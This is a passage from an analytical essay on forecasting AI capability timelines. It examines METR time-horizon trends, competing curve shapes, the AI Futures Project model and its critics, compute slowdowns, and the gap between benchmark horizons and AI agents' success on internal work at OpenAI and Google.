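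Kokotajlo was more confident in August because he thought the three methods agreed "independently". He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, so he had not deliberately made the methods agree. (Lifland, by contrast, had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs.) The agreement is some evidence that Kokotajlo had not badly misjudged the level of capability an AC requires, since each method estimates it differently.

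But all three methods then use the same model to forecast when AI will reach that level. If effective compute grows faster than the model predicts, all three dates will be too late. Both the revenue curve and the adjustment to the survey data also use the ECI. If METR's November estimate is right, the model had underestimated AI's effect on its own development, and comparing the three methods' results could not have revealed that error.

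The model's combined forecast avoids some of this overconfidence because the AI Futures Project mixes the three distributions rather than averaging the three dates. Mixing amounts to drawing some simulated futures from each method. If the three distributions are identical, the mixture is exactly as wide as one of them, so the extra confidence came only from Kokotajlo's later adjustment.

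## Whether the trend will keep its shape

Dates forecast by extending a trend line are right only if the trend keeps its shape. Growth is exponential when every doubling takes the same time, superexponential when each takes less time than the one before, and subexponential when each takes more. Saturating growth looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling.

An exponential trend is hard to distinguish from an S-shaped logistic curve while both are far below the logistic curve's ceiling. Suppose an exponential trend puts the horizon at 40 hours today. A logistic curve that matched it in the early years but has a ceiling of 1,000 hours would now be at 38.5 hours, a gap too small for METR to detect. At four months per doubling, the exponential would reach 125 work-years around the end of 2030, a level the logistic curve would never reach.

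Superexponential curves fitted to the same data can also give very different forecasts. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist titotal fitted two such curves to the 11 horizons METR had then published. Both have three adjustable parameters and fit about equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

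### Moss's four curves

Jonas Moss made the most thorough comparison of trend shapes in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the reanalysis that also started the dispute over 80% horizons. METR first estimates a horizon for each AI, then fits a line through the horizons. Moss combined these steps using item response theory, a method from educational testing that scores students and exam questions on a common scale.

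In his model, each AI has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Average difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes people, and individual tasks scatter around that line. The scatter is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. An AI's ability depends on its release date plus a random deviation, because systems released on the same day differ in ability.

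Moss then changed only the curve that relates ability to release date. If ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, because difficulty is linear in the logarithm of task length. The dates below are his averages for a 50% horizon, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Curve for ability | Growth of the horizon | 1 month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | exponential | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
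| Quadratic | superexponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | either side of exponential | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | levels off | almost never | almost never |

To compare the fits, he estimated how well each model predicts a result when fitted to all the other results. The four scores differed by at most about six points, which he considered too little to choose between the models. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.067 for all four.

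Choosing a quadratic trend instead of a linear one shifts the forecast date for one-month tasks by 10 months and the date for 125-year tasks by 31 months. For an 80% success rate on a randomly chosen task, the gap at 125 years grows to 44 months. Moss says all his intervals are too narrow because he treated METR's human completion times as exact.

### Why the prior decides

All four curves predicted METR's data about equally well, so a forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule will give each curve nearly the same probability as before.

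Moss's intervals imply roughly an 85% chance of a 125-year horizon before 2031 if ability grows quadratically, and almost no chance if it grows linearly or saturates. Two forecasters who agree about every measurement METR has made can therefore reach very different forecasts. One who gives the linear curve 70%, the quadratic 20% and the saturating one 10% should put the chance at 17%. If the other gives the linear curve 20% and the quadratic 70%, they should put it at 60%.

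Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date, but the data barely changed his initial estimate of that date. The power law, which can bend either way, favoured an upward bend. This is weaker evidence against a slowdown than it seems, because a power law can only slow gradually over the whole period, while a saturating curve can stay nearly straight until just before it flattens.

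Thomas Kwa replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and Moss had used only the newer task suite. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the full period best. Moss refitted the curves to all the data, and their scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. The longer series has a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows well. A line with a break might fit better, but Moss did not try one because the fits took too long to run.

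Some researchers still have firm views about the trend's shape. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton thinks it unreasonable to give more than about 5% probability to a superexponential fit to METR's 50% time horizons. Redwood Research, by contrast, thinks superexponential progress is already well under way on software tasks that are easy to check. The two claims don't quite contradict each other, because Hilton's is about what METR's measurements support, while Redwood's also draws on experience with recent systems.

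METR's later figures don't settle whether the trend will keep its shape. In January 2026 its doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, or 2.9 months, and the figure reported in November was about 3.6 months. If the curve were bending steadily upwards, the November doubling time should have been shorter. But METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, which may also cover different periods.

### A forecast of a plateau

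*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argues that the trend will level off. It fits S-shaped curves to METR's data, with one component for the abilities of base models and another for the gains from reasoning. In this fit, the first component passed its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The second was projected to reach its inflection point soon after the paper appeared in February 2026, after which the combined curve flattens.

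This curve fits the past better than METR's exponential, but it has more parameters, so the paper acknowledges that the comparison is not rigorous. Horizons have also kept growing, from about 12 hours that February to about a working week in September.

Until growth has clearly slowed, the data contain almost no information about the height at which an S-curve will level off. In titotal's demonstration with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, a logistic curve fitted to the scores implied that AI had already almost reached its maximum, which titotal didn't believe. A forecaster can reasonably give saturation some probability, but she can't learn from the fit where it will happen.

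### Infinitely many doublings in finite time

The AI Futures Model describes the shape with one parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, d. If the first doubling of the horizon takes a time t₁, the second takes d × t₁, the third d² × t₁, and so on. Growth is exponential if d is 1, superexponential if d is below 1 and subexponential if d is above 1. The time for n doublings is

t₁ × (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = t₁ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

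When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time never exceeds t₁/(1 − d). If the first doubling takes four months and d is 0.92, infinitely many doublings would fit into 50 months.

The next table starts from a horizon of one working week (40 hours) and a first doubling of four months.

| d | 1 work-month | 125 work-years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 8.5 months | 68 months | never |
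| 1 | 8.2 months | 50 months | never |
| 0.92 | 7.9 months | 33 months | 50 months |
| 0.85 | 7.6 months | 23 months | 27 months |

The choice of d hardly affects when the horizon reaches one work-month, but it moves the date for 125 work-years by almost four years. With d at 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite at about the time the exponential reaches 125 work-years.

In the full model, a doubling requires a certain increase in effective compute, and d reduces that requirement from one doubling to the next. The time a doubling takes also depends on how quickly effective compute is growing.

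The model's dates are very sensitive to d. One user tried other values in the model's December 2025 public version. With the default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 delayed superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to match the *AI 2027* scenario, raising it from 0.85 to 1 delayed superintelligence from December 2027 to November 2034. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa finds that changing d can put the arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on the value of d.

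Eli Lifland based his value of d largely on intuition. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that he estimated how hard it is to quadruple the horizon at different lengths, without looking at what his answers implied for d. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks gave a d of 0.93, and comparing the step from 1 to 4 weeks with the step from 1 to 4 years gave 0.7. Assuming 40-hour weeks, a d of 0.7 means that going from 1 to 4 years is only about 13% as hard as going from 1 to 4 weeks.

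No single value of d can match both answers. Lifland settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fits past horizons badly. If his intuitions are right, a curve with d = 0.92 bends too much at short horizons and too little at long ones.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added methods based on coding uplift and revenue. These make d less important, though they also depend on assumptions about shape.

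### The infinite-horizon argument

*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* defines inherent superexponentiality as faster-than-exponential growth that would occur even if AI did not substantially automate AI research. The main argument for it has four premises. It appears in METR's original paper, and the AI Futures Project has developed it further.

1. AI will eventually be better than human experts at coding tasks of every length.
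2. Such an AI would succeed on at least 80% of tasks however long they take people, so its 80% horizon would be infinite.
3. Someone will build it at some finite date, with a finite amount of effective compute.
4. An exponential curve is finite at every date.

If all four are true, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

The second premise is the most disputed. Even an AI that rarely makes fatal mistakes is more likely to make one on a longer task. If it has a chance ε of ruining the task in each hour of work, measured in human time, its success rate on a task of t hours is (1 − ε)ᵗ, and its 80% horizon is roughly 0.22/ε. One fatal mistake per 1,000 hours gives a horizon of about 220 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, but the horizon becomes infinite only if the error rate falls to zero.

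AI Futures Project replies that the horizon compares AI with people. Under its definition, an AI gets as much time for a task as a typical engineer at the company, and computing power in proportion. A much faster AI can use the extra time on long tasks to find its mistakes or start over. Suppose an engineer has a 2% chance of completing a very large project. A copy of her running 100 times as fast could make 100 independent attempts in the same time, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

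This works only if the copy can recognize the successful attempt. It can when the task is a program with good tests, but on a year-long project whose quality is hard to judge, 100 attempts may be little better than one. The attempts would also tend to share the same misunderstandings, so they would not be independent.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog objected that any AI is a finite system, so its time horizon might pass 1,000 or 10,000 years but could not be infinite. The group accepts that a finite horizon is possible, though less likely, and suggests that reaching an enormous one would still require faster-than-exponential growth. Whether it would depends on the doubling time. Starting from a horizon of one working week in September 2026, reaching a million work-years takes 25.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, exponential growth gets there in early 2035, less than a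 year after the model's default date for superintelligence. At seven months per doubling, it gets there in 2041. If the recent four-month pace is the right one, a very large finite horizon is only weak evidence for faster-than-exponential growth.

Even if all four premises are true, they give little indication of when the trend will start to bend. Horizons could keep growing exponentially until shortly before AI surpasses people at everything. The AI Futures Project thinks such a sudden change is unlikely, and Lifland expects the bend to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, which AI is only now approaching.

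Forecasters also risk circular reasoning. A forecaster who expects the curve to bend only because she expects general AI by 2035 can't use the bend as further evidence for 2035. She needs a separate reason to think that long doublings are easier.

The AI Futures Project argues that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires getting better at planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. Because those skills apply to nearly all long tasks, it expects an AI that improves at them to improve at many long tasks at once.

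titotal doubts this for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. Nor do METR's tasks show later doublings getting easier so far. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time above 30 minutes. But their data contain very few tasks longer than a day, so they can't test what happens at the lengths Lifland has in mind.

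### titotal's critique and the replies

titotal's main target was the timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. That model forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, much faster and more cheaply. Its authors gave just under half of the probability to a curve with d fixed at 0.9 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. They allowed for no uncertainty in d, or in the starting 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

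By the formula above, this curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival of the superhuman coder moved only to 2035. In titotal's view, a curve that behaves like this needed much stronger support than its authors had given.

They answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, not as the years pass. Going from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds to one of 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter, all 36 take under four years. If the doubling time shrinks at the same rate but only reaches 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes, they take about 159 years.

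The reply is sound, but it means that the starting horizon and the doubling time can't vary independently in a simulation. On this view, a forecaster who thinks METR has overstated today's horizon should also assume that doublings start getting easier later than she had thought.

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. With typical settings, the superexponential curve missed METR's earlier data. The model also implied that AI research in 2022 went at about 0.6 times the unassisted pace, although one of its authors had estimated that AI was speeding research up by 3–30%.

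AI Futures Project traced much of this to a bug. To find the speed-up halfway between today's 1.1x and a superhuman coder's 8.5x, the program took the geometric mean of the two, 3.06x. Lifland had meant it to take the geometric mean of the gains above 1x (0.1 and 7.5), which gives a speed-up of 1.87x. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched past horizons much better, and the exponential curve matched the earliest horizons worse. The group admitted that the good match was partly luck, since it had not checked the match before publishing.

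Fixing the bug delayed the median date for the superhuman coder by nine months. Together with other corrections, many prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Another complaint was that a curve graphed on the *AI 2027* website did not come from the model. The authors apologized and replaced the graph. They pointed out that their model's central run was slower in 2025 than the graphed curve, so plotting that run would have made new METR results look like stronger evidence for their forecast.

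titotal drew six curves through the same data to show how much freedom a forecaster has, giving each a plausible story but endorsing none of them. The dates below are when each curve reaches 80% horizons of 1.5 months and 10 years, the requirements that two of the *AI 2027* forecasters chose for a superhuman coder.

| Story | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
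| *AI 2027* superexponential, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster pace since 2024 is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The data have since ruled out the first two but not the other four. In September 2026 the best reported 50% horizon was about a working week, and the 80% horizon is always shorter.

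The *AI 2027* authors agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fitted well on their own blog. They still thought it worthwhile to work out one future in detail. Their next model, released in December 2025, starts its simulations in 2012 so that anyone can compare the results with what happened. It also drops a step based on RE-Bench that titotal had criticized. They moved further from titotal on superexponential growth, deciding they should have given it more weight from the start.

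### Slower growth of compute and staff

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the trend could bend downwards because AI companies can't increase computing power and staff at the present rate forever. Chip production, investment, recruitment and energy all have limits.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much this would matter. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and companies improve their algorithms by spending compute on experiments. Both horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive

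future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

where growth means the growth rate of the logarithm. If compute grows half as fast, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share algorithms, so they differ mainly in compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² = 0.91), though it levelled off slightly at the high end. Adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute raised R² to 0.95.

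OpenAI's own projection of its spending has compute growth slowing from about 2028. Under that projection, a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend. More distant targets are delayed longer because more of the doublings remain when the slowdown begins.

A slowdown delays milestones less when the forecast starts from today's higher horizons. Suppose the horizon is one working week in September 2026 and doubles every four months until January 2029, then every eight months. AI would still reach a horizon of one work-month in 2027, before the slowdown, but it would reach 125 work-years in late 2032 instead of late 2030.

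The model assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit progress. Adding human staff changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change much more. The model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware.

METR's study of Anthropic is evidence against strict proportionality between compute growth and progress, since METR attributed the company's faster progress to causes other than faster growth in training compute. If progress can speed up that much without faster compute growth, slower compute growth might also reduce progress by less than Whitfill and colleagues calculated.

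### AI-driven research

AI's help with research bends the trend upwards in calendar time, even if d is exactly 1. titotal noticed that this made the "exponential" runs of the *AI 2027* model superexponential. The modellers had meant exponential growth relative to effective compute, and they clarified their description.

A forecaster who sees time horizons growing faster has to decide how much of the change comes from automation, which METR's study of Anthropic suggests is a factor, and how much comes from later doublings being easier. If she lowers d until the curve fits the data and then adds a speedup from automation, she counts the same acceleration twice.

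Kwa built a model without d to see whether AI-driven research alone would be enough. It appears in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) and has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Software efficiency S improves at the rate

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so at f = 50% their effort on each one doubles, and at 99% it rises a hundredfold. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. The share f follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute and never quite reaches 100%.

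Kwa also built in a slowdown. Until 2029, compute grows 2.6x a year and staff numbers double each year. After that, compute growth gradually slows and staff numbers grow by 10% a year. Even so, the median run automates 99% of AI research in 2032, and in most runs research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. The 99% date falls after 2036 only if returns diminish rapidly and automation is also slow.

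These results show that a forecast for the early 2030s does not depend on horizons growing superexponentially. They are weaker evidence that the forecast is right, because Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, calls the parameter values educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact dates. He also could not usefully test the model against the past, because AI did very little research before 2025.

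Kwa avoided time horizons because he thinks they are too poorly defined to determine d. He expects direct measures of AI's help to give tighter estimates, but the evidence for that is mixed so far. For instance, the AI Futures Project's adjusted doubling time for coding uplift minus one could be almost five months instead of 3.5, because the two staff surveys behind it used different averaging methods.

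## From benchmark scores to the capability being forecast

One *AI 2027* forecaster required an 80% time horizon of 1.5 months for a superhuman coder, and another required 10 years. These requirements differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, their forecast dates would be 25 months apart even if they agreed about every measurement METR has made.

A trend in a score gives a date for a milestone only through an assumed link between the two. If the level the milestone requires and the speed of the trend are independent, the forecast is

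P(milestone by date T) = Σ P(requirement is h) × P(horizon reaches h by T)

where the sum runs over all the horizons h that the milestone might require. METR's data can narrow the second probability a great deal, but they say very little about the first. As long as an Automated Coder (AC) has not arrived, a forecaster learns that the requirement is longer than the best current horizon. That rules out only requirements of a few hours or days, which hardly anyone has proposed.

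### The horizon an Automated Coder would need

Using METR's trend to forecast when the AC will arrive requires an estimate of the time horizon it would need, and no company has built an AC to check that estimate against. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one in early 2026, a change the AI Futures Project attributes to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6."

This can be a sound reason. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, turned out to be as useful as Kokotajlo had expected an AI with a 36-hour horizon to be. Then a given horizon makes an AI more useful than he thought, and he would be right to divide the required horizon by three. But if the model impressed him because it could do longer tasks, he would be counting that strength again, because METR's measurement of it had already raised the present horizon in his forecast and supported a shorter doubling time.

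The group did point to evidence from outside the benchmark, noting that Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Revenue is a rough guide to usefulness, but it suggests that AI with horizons of a few hours was already worth a lot to programmers.

Kokotajlo's requirement refers to METR's tasks, and a year-long METR task may be much easier than a year-long project at a company. The requirement therefore combines a guess about how long a project an AC must be able to handle on the job with a guess about how many hours on METR's scale correspond to an hour of that work. There is now some evidence about the second guess.

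### What METR's tasks leave out

In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa listed the limits of time horizons. All the tasks in the suite were self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. METR also chose tasks that a program can score. AI companies can train their models on any such task, so Kwa thinks it is hard to write gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance.

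He also thinks it is unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gives it the usual feedback, or that it can do the whole project alone. Kwa says there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks at the time involved repeated exchanges with a person. A forecaster who requires a one-year horizon for an AC has to decide which meaning she intends.

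Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI operated a computer by looking at the screen. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and models' success rate, although the price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs.

A 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks. Kwa thinks some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty, and METR's whole suite had 228. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

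Kwa still defends the long-run trend. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so he expects even an error that grows with task length to have little effect on the doubling time. But he notes his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that METR has no human completion times for most of its longer tasks. If METR's estimates of those times are consistently too high or too low, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

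### Witkin's case against the chart

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace human workers. One of his complaints is about realism. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, which are features that make real work harder than a tidy test. None of the AIs in its 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result.

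Todd draws a different conclusion from the same ratings. AIs did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, which suggests that their performance on messy tasks lags by a fixed amount of time. This is useful evidence about the trend, but the systems tested are now well over a year old, and none of the tasks was as messy as original research.

Witkin also thinks METR's human times are too long. METR recruited people mostly through its employees' contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed. On real issues from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code worked 5 to 18 times as fast as the people METR hired. Much of the difference is probably because the maintainers already knew the code, so the difference may be smaller on tasks that need little background.

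Many readers replied that this error changes only the scale of the chart, not the rate of growth. Witkin answers that the error may be larger for long tasks than for short ones, since expertise can save days on a big project but only seconds on a trivial one. The true range of task lengths would then be narrower and the true doubling time longer.

To compare his objection with Kwa's defence, suppose METR estimates the length of the shortest tasks correctly and overstates the longest tenfold, with the error growing steadily in between. The real range of task lengths is then a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000, or 10 doublings instead of 13.3, so a measured doubling time of 4 months would really be 5.3 months. This would change a forecast for next year only modestly, but the 12.6 doublings from a working week to 125 work-years would take 17 months longer.

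He also objects that AIs may have seen the tasks in training. He identified 35 of the task families in METR's 2025 suite and found that 11 of them had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. Barry's later check makes this look less serious, because leaving out the public tasks changed most of the recent horizons only slightly, though Opus 4.6's changed more.

METR had not commented by the time Witkin's article appeared. A commenter argued that the chart clearly carries some information and so shouldn't be ignored, and asked Witkin to predict how much faster a differently chosen group of people would be, which would be a good test. Witkin has shown that METR's hours are a poor guide to the hours an expert needs. That is a reason to adjust a forecast, but he doesn't show that the adjustment would be so large that nothing useful would remain.

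### AI at work inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares the benchmark trend with data from inside AI companies. He derives from this data that, on the companies' own work, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also estimates this 80% horizon from ECI scores, using a rule of thumb that it doubles with every five points. The ECI estimates are 33 times as long as the internal figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which works out to roughly nine hours and six hours.

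The two kinds of data differ in almost every respect. OpenAI described its method in September 2026 and updated the method and results in November.

| | METR's benchmark | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | a fixed set of self-contained tasks | whatever researchers give to coding agents |
| Length | mostly the measured times of people new to the task | an estimate of how long a human would take |
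| Success | a program scores the result | an AI classifier judges the outcome, and OpenAI leaves out uncertain cases |
| Human help | none | none in the November success rates |

METR and OpenAI may measure task length differently, which could explain much of the gap. METR counts the hours a newcomer to the code would need. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the hours its own staff would need, since they know the code, the 5-to-18-fold difference that METR found on its own code might apply here too. That would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. OpenAI mentions only the time "a human" would take, so this correction can't be made with confidence.

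The rule about human help makes the internal figures stricter. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) confirms that the November rates count only tasks completed without intervention. An agent that needs one answer from a person therefore fails the task, even though an engineer could ask a colleague the same question without being considered to have failed. Naam partly allows for this by raising OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

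Other features probably make the agents look more capable than they are. The cases OpenAI excludes as uncertain likely include work that is hard to judge, where AI tends to do worse. TechRadar also mentions that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix, and a classifier may miss some of those.

Success rates also differ widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. The overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of requests. If 10% of all requests shifted from writing this code to monitoring training runs, the overall rate would rise by 5.4 percentage points without any improvement in AI.

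Google has published figures for only one period, in a chart that Naam describes as very similar to OpenAI's. The difference between 33 and 41 could easily come from the two companies' staff asking for different things. The comparison does show that AI is much less reliable on real research work than a reader of METR's chart would expect, probably by a factor of several even after allowing for the units.

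### A constant gap or a growing one

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stays that size and each doubling takes four months, AI will reach any given level at work 20 months after it reaches that level on the benchmark. With Google's 41-fold gap, the delay is 21 months. A published 80% horizon may easily be wrong by a factor of two, so either delay could be four months longer or shorter.

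How much a forecaster should add to her date for an AC depends on whether her requirement already allows for a gap. Kokotajlo's one year on METR's scale is about 2,000 hours, which is equivalent to 61 hours of OpenAI's own work if the gap is 33-fold. A forecaster who thinks an AI could replace engineers once it reliably handles projects of that length, about a week and a half, has no reason to change her date. One who meant a year of real projects should add the full 20 months. According to Naam, METR had estimated that experts might be up to ten times as fast as its measured times. A forecaster who had already allowed for a tenfold gap needs to add only 1.7 doublings, or about seven months.

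A growing gap is a bigger problem, because the horizon on real work then doubles more slowly than the benchmark horizon. The table starts in October 2026, with 80% horizons of 8.8 hours on the benchmark and 16 minutes on real work.

| Horizon | Doubling time | 1 work-month | 1 work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 4 months | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| Real work, constant gap | 4 months | November 2029 | early 2031 |
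| Real work, gap doubles every year | 6 months | June 2031 | March 2033 |
| Real work, gap doubles every 8 months | 8 months | December 2032 | May 2035 |

With an eight-month doubling time, the delay is nearly five years for the nearer target and six for the more distant one.

Naam believes the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. This finding covers only one company over four months. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the ECI. At five points per doubling, that benchmark trend would have produced only about 1.1 doublings in those four months.

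The November report allows a rough check over a longer period. Between March and October, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and OpenAI reports a rise from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we assign all tasks in each group the length at its logarithmic midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), we can draw METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month. The results depend on whether we let the curve's slope change between March and October.

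| Success rate | Slope of the curve | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | different each month | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | different each month | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% | same in both months | 37 minutes | 150 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80% | same in both months | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

OpenAI's index implies that benchmark horizons grew 3.8-fold over those seven months. The gap at 80% success therefore nearly triples in the second row and stays about the same in the fourth. Both rows use the same four success rates.

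The 80% horizon is so unstable because it is far below the lengths of the tasks used to estimate it. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 31% instead of 35%, the separate curve for that month would give an 80% horizon of 32 minutes instead of 16. A lower success rate on long tasks makes the curve steeper, which raises the estimated success rate on short ones. OpenAI sorts its tasks into more than two groups by length, so Naam probably had better data for his estimate than these four numbers. But Barry found that a single slope for all AIs predicted METR's results best. If the same is true of work inside OpenAI, the gap has hardly changed.

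Researchers also gave their agents different work as the year went on. OpenAI found that they were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, so a three-hour task in October may have been harder than one in March, which would hide some of the progress. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. They may have learned what the agents are good at.

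So there is good evidence of a gap but only weak evidence that it is growing. It could plausibly grow, because companies train AI most heavily on tasks a computer can check. A forecaster might reasonably give a growing gap a probability of a third or a half. That would considerably widen her forecast for the 2030s but barely change her forecast for the next year.

### Faster research before full automation

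An unreliable AI can still save people time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time. If she spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and does the task herself whenever the agent fails, the task takes her 117 minutes on average, so she works about 1.5 times as fast. The advantage disappears if instructing and checking take 83 minutes, so the gain depends at least as much on how easy the work is to check as on the agent's horizon.

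The best reply to Naam is that a company's research can speed up while AI still fails at much of the messy work. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, which is compatible with an 80% time horizon of minutes on real tasks. Forecasts based on how much AI speeds up research would then be less affected by the gap between benchmarks and real tasks than forecasts based on time horizons.

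Other evidence on acceleration is less favourable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of it. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's speed-up, so AI's share is uncertain.

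AI may also help with parts of research without reaching the later milestones. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the results. But a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to be good at this kind of work, and faster coding does not show that AI is getting close to that.

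The AC is a less demanding milestone, because its definition compares AI without human engineers to human engineers without AI. AI could win that comparison by writing a lot of routine code, while researchers handled some of the messy work. Forecasters can also ask people about that choice directly, without going through a time horizon. OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In another internal poll, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer paired with a model from 2024.

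An AC would require the company to give up all its software engineers, so 40% is still well short. The survey question also differs from the definition of an AC because it covers three months and whole teams, and the 101 respondents don't make OpenAI's staffing decisions. But if the survey were repeated every few months, forecasters would have a trend in something close to the milestone itself, and would no longer need to guess how many hours on METR's tasks correspond to an AC.

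## Correcting a model that is known to be biased

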